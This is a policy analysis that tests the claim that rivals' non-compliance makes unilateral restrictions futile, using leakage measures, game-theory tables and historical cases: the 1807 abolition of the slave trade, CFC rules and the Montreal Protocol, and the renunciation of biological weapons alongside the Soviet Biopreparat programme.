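# How often has the claim that adversaries won't comply been right about regulation?

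## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

When a government proposes to restrict something dangerous, opponents often reply that rival countries will carry on regardless, so the restriction will achieve nothing, or will do harm by handing the business to people with fewer scruples. The argument turns up in debates on weapons, chemicals, medicine, banking and trade, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds a version of it in AI policy, where each great power cites the other. It has no settled name, so this report calls it "the futility claim". It is made against unilateral restraint, meaning a restriction that one country, or one bloc such as the European Union, adopts before its rivals do. A rival is whoever the opponents expect not to follow, which can be a hostile state, a competing economy or sometimes just a foreign firm.

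People tend to state the claim in one breath, as though it were a single fact, but it has several steps. Rivals will refuse a comparable rule, or accept it and cheat. Because they carry on, the harm will happen anyway. Therefore the country is better off without the rule. Any of these steps can fail while the one before it holds. A rival may refuse the rule and yet do too little of the activity to matter. Or rivals may undo a good part of the benefit, and what remains may still be worth the price. So the test asks three things about each past restriction:

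- Behaviour: did rivals fail to adopt a comparable restriction within about ten years, or cheat on it?
- Effect: did their conduct cancel at least half of the intended benefit?
- Inference: would the restraining country have done better without the rule?

The ten-year limit and the one-half threshold are conventions. Ten years gives foreign legislatures time to act but keeps a rule's supporters from claiming credit when a rival adopts it two generations later. A rival can fail the behaviour test by openly declining the restriction (open defection) or by accepting it and secretly breaking it (covert cheating). In the last question, "better" means closer to what the rule's supporters wanted from it, after accounting for its drawbacks.

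### Measuring the effect

Climate economists already have a measure for the second question. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any activity that somebody can count:

L = (rise in rivals' activity caused by the rule) ÷ (cut at home)

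net reduction = cut at home × (1 − L)

Suppose a country cuts its output of some pollutant by 100 tonnes, and foreign factories produce 30 tonnes more as a result. L is then 0.3, and world output falls by 70 tonnes. The futility claim would be right that rivals did not follow but wrong about the effect, since they cancelled less than half of the cut. If L is 1, the rule has no net effect. If L is above 1, the rule increases the world total and is self-defeating in the strict sense. The IPCC discusses models that give such results for carbon, and the real-world conditions that make them unlikely. L can also be negative. If the rule leads rivals to cut 20 tonnes of their own, L is −0.2 and the net reduction is 120 tonnes.

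Most of the difficulty lies in the words "caused by the rule." Suppose foreign output in the example rose by 80 tonnes, but growing demand would have added 50 of those without the rule. Only the other 30 count as leakage. A critic who compared foreign output before and after the rule would report leakage of 0.8 instead of 0.3 and declare the rule a failure. IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, reproduces a glossary definition of *leakage effect* that avoids this error by measuring the home cut against a baseline and counting only "induced changes" elsewhere. Nobody observes the baseline, the world without the rule, so every value of L is an estimate, which leaves room for advocacy. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, from Resources for the Future, points out that policymakers who speak of the "risk" of leakage, rather than observed leakage, give themselves a lot of latitude.

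Some benefits can't be measured in tonnes. A country that refuses to export a sensitive product wants to deny the buyer a capability, and the closest thing to leakage in that case is foreign availability, the extent to which the buyer can get an equivalent product from someone else. For a ban on a weapon, what counts as "half of the benefit" is a matter of judgement.

### Three situations the claim can describe

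Whether a rival will refuse to comply depends on what refusing is worth to it. In a simple example, two countries each choose either to restrain themselves or to carry on. A country that carries on earns a private gain but does 2 units of harm to each country, including itself. The tables below list the home country's result first and the rival's second, with zero as the result for each when both restrain themselves.

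Let the private gain be 3.

| | Rival restrains | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Home carries on | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever the rival does, home ends up 1 better by carrying on, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore carry on and finish at −1, when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people who make the futility claim usually seem to have in mind. Bruckner, Edenhofer and colleagues describe climate policy in this way, with a single country doing best by emitting more when others cut their emissions. Here the claim is right about behaviour, and for a country acting alone its inference is right too. But the payoffs can change, and a penalty of more than 1 on whoever carries on would reverse both countries' choices.

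The activity may instead be worth 3 when the other side is doing it too, and 1 otherwise. This is roughly true of a weapon that a country wants mainly because its neighbour has one.

| | Rival restrains | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Home carries on | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |

In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, each country prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and to carry on if the other carries on. The claim that adversaries won't comply can then be self-fulfilling, because two governments that believe it of each other will both carry on and so confirm each other's belief. Since each needs assurance that the other will show restraint, verification, or checking that the other side is complying, can help them more than punishment.

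Finally, let the gain be 1 in every case.

| | Rival restrains | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Home carries on | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Restraint is now the better choice even if the rival carries on, since −2 is better than −3. The rival may still defect, by mistake or because its own gain is larger than the table shows. The advice would then be wrong even though the prediction was correct.

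These tables leave leakage out. They assume that the rival does no more of the activity when home stops. If it takes up a fraction L of what home gave up, home suffers 2L units of extra harm, and restraint alone pays only when

gain forgone < harm avoided × (1 − L)

In the last table the gain is 1 and the harm is 2, so unilateral restraint is worthwhile as long as leakage stays below one half. If the home country counts a rival's gain as its own loss, as it would in an arms race, that loss is added to the forgone gain on the left-hand side. Two real countries may also need different tables, which matters for the oldest well-documented example.

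### A trial run: Britain and the slave trade, 1807

Britain's abolition of its own slave trade isn't included in the count, but it shows how cases are scored. British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved Africans transported between 1791 and 1805 (Kaufmann and Pape, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, 1999). Parliament was proposing to give up the largest share of a growing business during wartime, without a promise from any other country to do the same.

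Opponents had seen the difficulty early. Sir William Young told the Commons in 1794 that other European nations would carry on the slave trade if Britain abandoned it, according to Masonic Periodicals, an archive of old magazines. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Eldon gave his "firm opinion" on 2 January 1807 that abolition would fail unless other powers agreed to it. In the Commons on 23 February, General Gascoyne said that without other states the promoters "would defeat their own object", and that the Portuguese were already writing to Liverpool to hire captains and ships. On 6 March, Sir Charles Pole said an abandoned trade would be "immediately taken up by the enemy", who would strengthen his navy with it. He moved to delay the ban until 1812 and lost by 175 votes to 17.

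The bill's supporters answered with a moral argument and a forecast. Lord Grenville, moving the *Slave Trade Abolition Bill* in the Lords that February, made the moral argument that a man might as well justify robbery by saying that a gang of bandits was ready to commit it if he did not. Lord Howick added in the Commons that every other nation could make the same objection, so the argument went round in a circle, much as in the stag hunt. For the forecast, Grenville argued that the war had shut France and Spain out of the trade, "and where is Portugal to find capital to carry it on?" Howick put Portugal's trade at less than a sixth of Britain's.

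The forecast was badly wrong. The estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* database give the number of captives who left Africa under each flag, here in thousands:

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 |
| Spain | 6 | 168 | 401 |
| All others | 580 | 264 | 70 |
| Total | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 |

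Portugal's slave trade had been about nine-tenths the size of Britain's, and it then nearly doubled. Some of the capital came from Britain. In a review of work on abolition, *The New York Review of Books* (1988) notes that British credit, insurance and manufactured goods helped make the illegal trade so profitable.

The opponents were right about behaviour. Denmark and the United States banned the trade at about the same time as Britain, though Kaufmann and Pape say that the US government did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using the American flag. Spain and Portugal signed treaties with Britain in 1817, but their traders kept sailing. Brazil agreed to a treaty in 1826 that made the trade illegal for its nationals from March 1830, according to SlaveVoyages' timeline, but it did not seriously enforce a ban until 1850. Cuba followed in 1867. Both acted under British coercion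 and far outside a ten-year window.

The effect is harder to score. Between the first and last columns of the table, the British figure fell by about 749,000, while the Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian figures together rose by about 1,021,000. The ratio of 1.36 is a poor measure of leakage, and doesn't show that abolition enlarged the trade, because soaring demand for sugar, coffee and cotton would have drawn in more ships whatever Parliament did, and the other flags were shrinking for reasons that included war and the revolution in Haiti. A better comparison is with a world in which Britain had stayed in the trade. Eltis attempted this in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987), and the New York Review reports his estimate that an open British trade between 1811 and 1830 would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans across the Atlantic. At the pace of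 1776–1800, British ships would have taken about 600,000 people in those twenty years. If the world total fell by 250,000, foreign traders replaced the other 350,000, and leakage was a little under 0.6. This estimate is rough. It would be higher if the British trade had kept growing, and lower if the world total fell by more than Eltis's minimum. Still, the opponents were probably right about the effect as well, by a small margin.

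Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it roughly 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. The navy, the courts and the diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of that cost. The largest items are income that Britain gave up and others gained: 0.55 points from the slave trade and its supplies, and 0.54 from lost exports to the British West Indies. The British colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. The total includes the effects of freeing the slaves in the British colonies after 1833, so it overstates the cost of the 1807 act alone. Eltis also argues that abolition greatly hindered British economic expansion.

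Someone who cares only about national income should therefore conclude that Pole was entirely right. But Grenville had based the bill on justice, and by that standard Britain had stopped committing the crime and at least a quarter of a million people had escaped the crossing. The rule achieved enough of what its supporters wanted to be worth having, so the inference fails. The three answers are yes, probably yes, and no. Brazilian and Cuban planters belong in the first table, and Britain belongs in the last once Parliament's own guilt is counted as a harm, as Parliament counted it.

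The rivals' payoffs also changed. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), an economics blog's summary of new research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the naval patrols captured some 1,600 ships but reduced the trade only modestly. The large drop came with Brazil's law of 1850, which Britain had helped bring about through an 1845 act that let the Royal Navy seize Brazilian slave ships. Few governments would spend so much or push so hard. Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because they consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, so it is a poor guide to what restraint normally costs.

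### How the twelve cases were chosen

The count covers more ordinary rules, where a government restricted, or set out to restrict, something it regarded as harmful while an identifiable rival remained free to carry on, and where the public record shows what the rival did next. The cases are CFCs, biological weapons, chemical weapons, genetic engineering, human embryo editing, European data protection, export controls on encryption, on satellites and on advanced chips, the American ban on bribing foreign officials, bank capital rules, and taxes on share trading. The count includes cases even if nobody is on record making the futility claim at the time. The cases come from enough fields that no one industry decides the result, but they are not a random sample, and they largely exclude restrictions that governments dropped because of the futility claim before they began. The chip controls are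 less than ten years old, so their score is provisional.

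## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them ideal for refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. They are also so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to Resources (1982), a magazine on environmental economics, a 1 percent loss of ozone would cause about 4 percent more skin cancers.

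Few cases seem to suit the futility claim better than CFCs. They mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a British factory does Americans as much harm as a tonne from an American one. No country could protect the ozone above it by acting alone, and none made most of the world's supply. In the mid-1970s the United States produced about 40 percent of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, Western Europe 37 percent and Eastern Europe 11 percent, according to figures in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*.

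### The aerosol ban of 1978

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC-11 and CFC-12 use in 1974, according to McDonald (1989) in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy. Consumers turned against the cans before the federal government did. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and Oregon banned them. Federal regulators then prohibited nearly all CFC propellants, with exemptions for essential uses. The EPA's part of the ban took effect on 15 October 1978 (Nangle 1989, *Stratospheric Ozone*).

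The futility claim is hard to find in the record before the ban. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the chemical company DuPont's role in the CFC controversy, describes a campaign that relied on scientific doubt and cost. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

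The claim was made later, about the ban's results. In March 1987 Commerce Department officials wrote, in questions for a White House meeting, that unilateral action in the 1970s "did not produce a reduction in CFC emissions" and that a second attempt "would be no more successful" (Reagan Library, *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)*, 2024). McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a libel trial transcript, includes an article read out in court, which reports that American CFC suppliers and users had also urged the country not to repeat the ban, because it had "killed US jobs" and done little to reduce world emissions.

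Some countries did follow. Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFC propellants, Nangle reports, and Australia cut its use of them by two-thirds. But the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union and the rival that mattered most, cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by only 30 percent from the 1976 level and promised not to add production capacity. In 1987 the EEC still used about 137,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in spray cans, just over half of its consumption.

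The futility claim was right about the EEC's behaviour, but only narrowly if the ten-year limit is read literally. The EEC's governing council decided to join an international treaty on CFCs on 14 October 1988, one day short of ten years after the EPA's rule took effect. It accepted a cap on total production that day, with cuts to follow. European aerosol makers separately agreed to reduce their use of CFCs by 90 percent, but not until the end of 1990.

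### How much of the foreign growth was leakage?

The production figures seem at first to support the Commerce Department. Companies that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, most of them American, European and Japanese, made 812,522 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974. Their output dropped below 600,000 tonnes in 1982, but by 1987 it was back up to 806,476, according to McDonald. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

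Most of the increase in foreign output between 1974 and 1987 had causes other than the ban. The EPA's shares imply that American firms made about 45 percent of the 1974 total, or 365,000 tonnes, excluding Eastern Europe, which mostly didn't report. In 1987 they made 242,000 tonnes, about 123,000 less, while foreign output had risen by about 117,000. Attributing that whole rise to the ban would put leakage at 0.95, which is too high.

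Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the growth to refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam, which the ban did not cover and which were growing in America too. US production of CFC-12 rose by 14 percent in 1986 and of CFC-11 by 24 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that foreign factories simply took over the banned business. World output stayed below its 1974 peak until at least 1983, and it would hardly have fallen if they had.

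Foreign producers had little business to take over. An American deodorant company that switched to a different propellant no longer bought CFCs from anyone, and companies could not avoid the rules by importing finished cans, because the rules covered sale as well as manufacture. High transport costs also kept production close to large markets. American producers lost market share mainly because their own customers stopped buying CFCs.

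Two kinds of leakage remain plausible. First, the ban left American producers with spare capacity, and their inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. Cheap CFCs may have encouraged more use elsewhere. Second, Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in the late 1980s, argued that other countries had felt less need to act once they saw the United States cutting its emissions. Nangle answers that American inaction would also have discouraged them from acting.

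Neither effect is likely to have cancelled half of the ban's reduction. If half of American output in 1974 went into spray cans, the ban removed roughly 180,000 tonnes a year. To cancel half of that, the ban would have had to cause about 90,000 tonnes a year of foreign production, or nearly four-fifths of all the foreign growth between 1974 and 1987. The estimate is rough, because consumers would have given up some of the cans without a ban. It also ignores the benefit of delayed emissions. Spray cans release their gas at once, while refrigerators and foam hold it for years, so emissions took longer than production to return to their old level.

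Chemical companies bore most of the costs. McDonald points out that the ban also made the later treaty harder for Americans to meet. European countries could make their first cuts by giving up CFC spray cans, but Americans had already done so and had to start with uses that were harder to replace. Still, the United States had replaced a dangerous chemical where replacing it was cheapest, and most of the reduction lasted. For the aerosol ban, the answer is yes on behaviour, probably no on effect, and no on inference.

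### The argument against acting alone, 1986–1987

In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which nobody had predicted. Pressure for further limits on CFCs returned, and so did the claim that America could not act alone. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support limits on world emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade group that DuPont had helped found, took a similar position. Its director, Kevin Fay, told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted "widespread participation among other countries" (*EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

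Senior officials agreed that America shouldn't act alone. Thomas told a congressional subcommittee in March 1987 that controls at home might weaken the pressure on other countries to reach a global agreement. At the same hearing Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the United States "cannot resolve alone" such a problem. In its talking points, the US Department of State called unilateral controls "the worst possible outcome" for American industry.

 

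The Commerce Department and the negotiators started from the same premise but reached opposite conclusions. Commerce saw "little prospect" of getting other countries into a treaty that year and advised against controls, while Thomas and Benedick wanted the treaty first. Commerce had reason to be pessimistic, because talks in Vienna had ended in February without serious progress. The chairman envisaged a freeze and a 20 percent cut, which Benedick called "simply ridiculous". West Germany was ready for 50 percent, and Britain was at the opposite extreme. Seven months after the Vienna talks, on 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

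The threat of unilateral American rules helped persuade DuPont, the largest producer, to support a treaty. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and the settlement required the agency to either propose regulations or justify not doing so. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, officials at DuPont and the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were coming unless industry acted, and DuPont preferred milder international rules.

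### How the Montreal Protocol changed the choice

The protocol froze each industrial country's production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then required a 20 percent cut by 1993 and a 50 percent cut by 1998. The limits applied to a weighted total:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each gas × its ozone-depletion potential)

CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0 and CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, has one of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of each count as 180 tonnes toward the cap. Each government could choose its own mix of CFCs under the cap. Negotiators regulated production and trade because only a few companies made CFCs, while the users were too scattered to monitor.

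The treaty would not bind any country until at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The United States had pushed for a much higher threshold of 90 percent of production, to protect its industry from producers that stayed out. The Los Angeles Times (1987) complained in an editorial that this would have given every producing country a veto.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990 and exports to them starting in January 1993. They also had to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and then ban imports of those from non-members. Later they would consider extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could include televisions and computers. Commerce officials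 thought that tracing CFCs in assembled goods "borders on the impossible". A non-member that met the treaty's limits could keep trading, so the clause made market access depend on compliance, as European data law later would.

The economist Scott Barrett's work on self-enforcing agreements, including the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains why such a clause matters. No world government can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty holds only if each member does better inside than outside and members would actually carry out any punishment they threaten. In Barrett's models, treaties with no such punishment tend to attract few members or achieve little.

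To illustrate the effect, suppose ten identical countries are each deciding whether to phase out CFCs. Doing so costs a country 6.5 and is worth 2 to every country, including itself. Under the trade clause, an outsider also loses 1 for every member it can no longer trade with. The example ignores what members lose when that trade stops. The table shows one country's result.

| Other countries already in | Stay out, no trade clause | Stay out, with trade clause | Join |
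|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |

Without the clause, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and a country's payoff is always 4.5 higher if it stays out. With the clause, staying out is best only while the treaty has four or fewer members. Once it has five, each additional country gains by joining. The minimum participation rule helps countries reach that point, since none is bound until enough others have ratified.

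Barrett also explains why the threat to restrict trade was believable. Restricting trade usually hurts the country that does it, so countries are tempted to make the threat and then back down. But if members had kept buying from non-members, CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their output back. The trade ban prevented that leakage, so members had their own reason to enforce it.

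Poorer countries needed a further incentive to join. Suppose a phase-out costs one country 12.5 instead of 6.5. Even with nine others inside, it gets 7.5 by joining and 9 by staying out. A payment of 2 would make joining the better choice, and the nine members would together gain 18 from its phase-out. The real treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay. In 1990 a meeting in London added a fund to help pay for their transition and a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. McDonald reported in 1989 that China and India were believed to be holding back partly to see what help they would get. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so money may have mattered at least as much as trade for the two most important holdouts.

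The trade clause also doesn't explain Europe's change of mind very well. By early 1989 the EEC's council was calling for cuts of up to 85 percent, far more than the treaty required. The scientific evidence had become much stronger, and companies had begun to see a future without CFCs.

### DuPont's interest in a world market

DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It then dropped the work because customers had no reason to pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal. In its 1986 statement, the company said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the right incentives existed. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Users could afford this, since CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator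 or an air conditioner.

DuPont's argument that only joint action would work was sound, and it also suited the company. A rule that applied only in America would have left DuPont's European competitors free to sell cheap CFCs everywhere else. A worldwide limit would create a market for the more expensive substitutes, in which a company with DuPont's research budget could expect to do well. The CFC business was also barely profitable by then, so DuPont had less to lose.

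DuPont does not seem to have wanted a ban all along. When the treaty was signed in Montreal, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that she saw no need for its cuts because there was "no imminent hazard". DuPont announced a full phase-out only in March 1988, days after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political will, scientific evidence and commercial incentives together. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also says that economic arguments played a significant role in the American decision to lead.

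The substitutes then spread faster than DuPont had planned. Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity tests while competing to build the first factories. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for a replacement solvent. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

### The factories that cheated

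Under the strengthened treaty, all countries were to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010. Governments report their own production, so a factory that hides its output from its government also hides it from the treaty. Air samples provide an independent check. Scientists measure the concentration of CFC-11 at remote stations around the world and know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it, which lets them work out emissions:

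emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

Old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, so some emissions were bound to continue, but they should have kept falling. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed sharply. This meant that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making the gas again.

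Remote stations can show that emissions have risen but can't easily show where. To locate the source, researchers used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which take frequent readings downwind of the Asian mainland. The readings jump when the wind has crossed a source. Researchers use computer models of the weather to trace the polluted air back along its path, then find the pattern of emissions that best fits all the jumps. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for a large part of the global rise, but the network of stations was too sparse to locate the rest.

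The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected plants and closed illegal ones. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes a year to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the cheating began. The evidence points to firms evading Chinese law rather than to a government decision, though weak enforcement had let them do it for years.

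Measurements published in 2026 show China's emissions of CFC-12 falling too, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because emissions from old equipment would decline anyway. The record on HFC-23 is worse. This gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of some plastics. It doesn't harm ozone but is a very powerful greenhouse gas, and a 2016 amendment brought it under the protocol. China and India, the main producers of HCFC-22, reported measures that should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Either factories were destroying less of the gas than they reported, or somebody was making HCFC-22 in secret. The discrepancy remains unresolved. Nobody wants to buy HFC-23, and destroying it costs money, so producers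 lack the commercial interest that helped to replace CFCs.

The extra 7,000 tonnes emitted from eastern China, though, amount to less than 1 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that reporting companies made in 1987, the year of the original treaty. The factories must have produced more than they emitted, because new foam traps much of its gas, but even several times as much would not come close to canceling half of the treaty's benefit. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

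For the Montreal Protocol, the futility claim was wrong about behaviour, about the effect, and in its inference that acting alone would not be worthwhile. Rivals adopted the restriction and mostly kept to it, apart from a limited episode of covert cheating. EPA estimates reproduced by Barrett put the American benefit from the protocol at $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars, against a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefit would still have been $1,373 billion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved many decades later, but the $1,373 billion estimate would have to be about 65 times too high before acting alone stopped being worthwhile.

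## Biological and chemical weapons

A country that bans biological weapons has to consider that a rival may sign the same ban and break it undetected for years, as the Soviet Union did. A laboratory that grows anthrax for bombs normally releases nothing and looks much like a vaccine plant from outside, whereas a factory that breaks the CFC treaty releases a gas that distant monitoring stations can pick up.

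Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or other living agents that make people, animals or crops ill. Chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve gas, poison their victims. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let countries make and store them. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and in 1997 it joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires inspections.

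### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The announcement followed a six-month review by the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy.

The review set out four choices. The country could keep a full arsenal, or keep only "incapacitating" germs, which make most victims ill for about a week without killing them. It could give up the weapons but continue offensive and defensive research. Or it could limit itself to defensive research, plus just enough offensive work to guard against surprises. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, backed the last choice, according to briefing papers in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare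 Policy*, a collection of documents from the period.

At a preparatory meeting on 30 October, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the Joint Chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said that the United States had "zero capability" of telling whether a country could produce germ weapons without inspecting the sites. He also warned that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, America might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal "not matched by the U.S." On 18 November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, told Nixon, "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested." He said that America's own germ weapons were mainly a deterrent and cost only $7 million a year, and that if the factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, closed, reopening it would take two or three years.

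Wheeler's argument was a cautious form of the futility claim. He argued that the United States should keep its own weapons because it could not find out what the Soviet Union was doing, but he did not predict that the Soviets would sign a treaty and break it. He was right about the lack of intelligence. The CIA's representative at the October meeting said that the agency had no information on Soviet plans.

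The case against biological weapons didn't depend on Soviet behaviour. A germ attack goes unnoticed for days, until its victims fall ill. The country under attack must then work out who did it, strike back and wait for its own germs to take effect. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, guessed that incubation would take two weeks and retaliation two more. The germs might also spread beyond their target, and in an all-out nuclear war they would add little to the destruction. Staff of the National Security Council concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Wheeler himself said that the United States would have to answer a germ attack with a massive conventional or nuclear one, which left little use for American germs. Later in the meeting he conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal programme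 "pointed to defense".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had a different objection. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, describe his visit to Fort Detrick, the army's germ-warfare laboratory in Maryland, where he asked why the country made anthrax. His guide replied that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought that a rich country with nuclear weapons should want war to stay expensive. If he was right, the American programme did harm even without the weapons being used, because it showed poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

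Officials also saw that giving up biological weapons unilaterally would change the value of a treaty to the United States. Britain had proposed a ban on the weapons without routine inspections. A country that gave up its arsenal because of such a treaty risked that others would cheat. But Richard Pedersen of the State Department pointed out that if the United States was giving up the weapons anyway, it could support the treaty for whatever benefits it brought. Kissinger wanted the argument put to the president.

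### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its first members. Members promised never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins unless the kind and amount suited a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. The same flask of anthrax may therefore be legal in a vaccine project but illegal in a weapons project. The convention, which the chief American negotiator, James Leonard, called a "gentleman's agreement", provided for no inspectors to tell the difference, because American officials thought the Soviet government would never admit them.

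The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. At about the time it signed the convention, its leaders decided to expand the work and use new genetic engineering techniques. They gave much of it to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. One programme, code-named Ferment, developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, targeted livestock and crops. Biopreparat had a centre for bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and one for viruses, called Vector, in Siberia. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make anthrax by the tonne.

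Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. This is only one insider's estimate, but the size of the network makes a number in the tens of thousands believable. The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the scientists bred anthrax that resisted several drugs, and war plans called for waves of plague to kill survivors of nuclear attacks on American cities. The NSC staff had considered this use in 1969 and called the threat "credible but tenuous".

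The secret began to come out in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In January 1984 the American government formally accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but it had no witness from inside the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested to Moscow in May 1990, and President George H. W. Bush then met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Camp David. Internal papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up.

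In April 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed and renounced it. American and British experts visited some Biopreparat sites, but the military laboratories stayed closed to them. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its yearly report on arms control compliance, says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and still has an offensive one. The public evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The department cites Russia's incomplete declarations, a law against disclosing the Soviet work, and the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, which could also serve defensive research. Any other evidence it has is presumably secret. The department also finds North Korea in violation and assesses that Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research.

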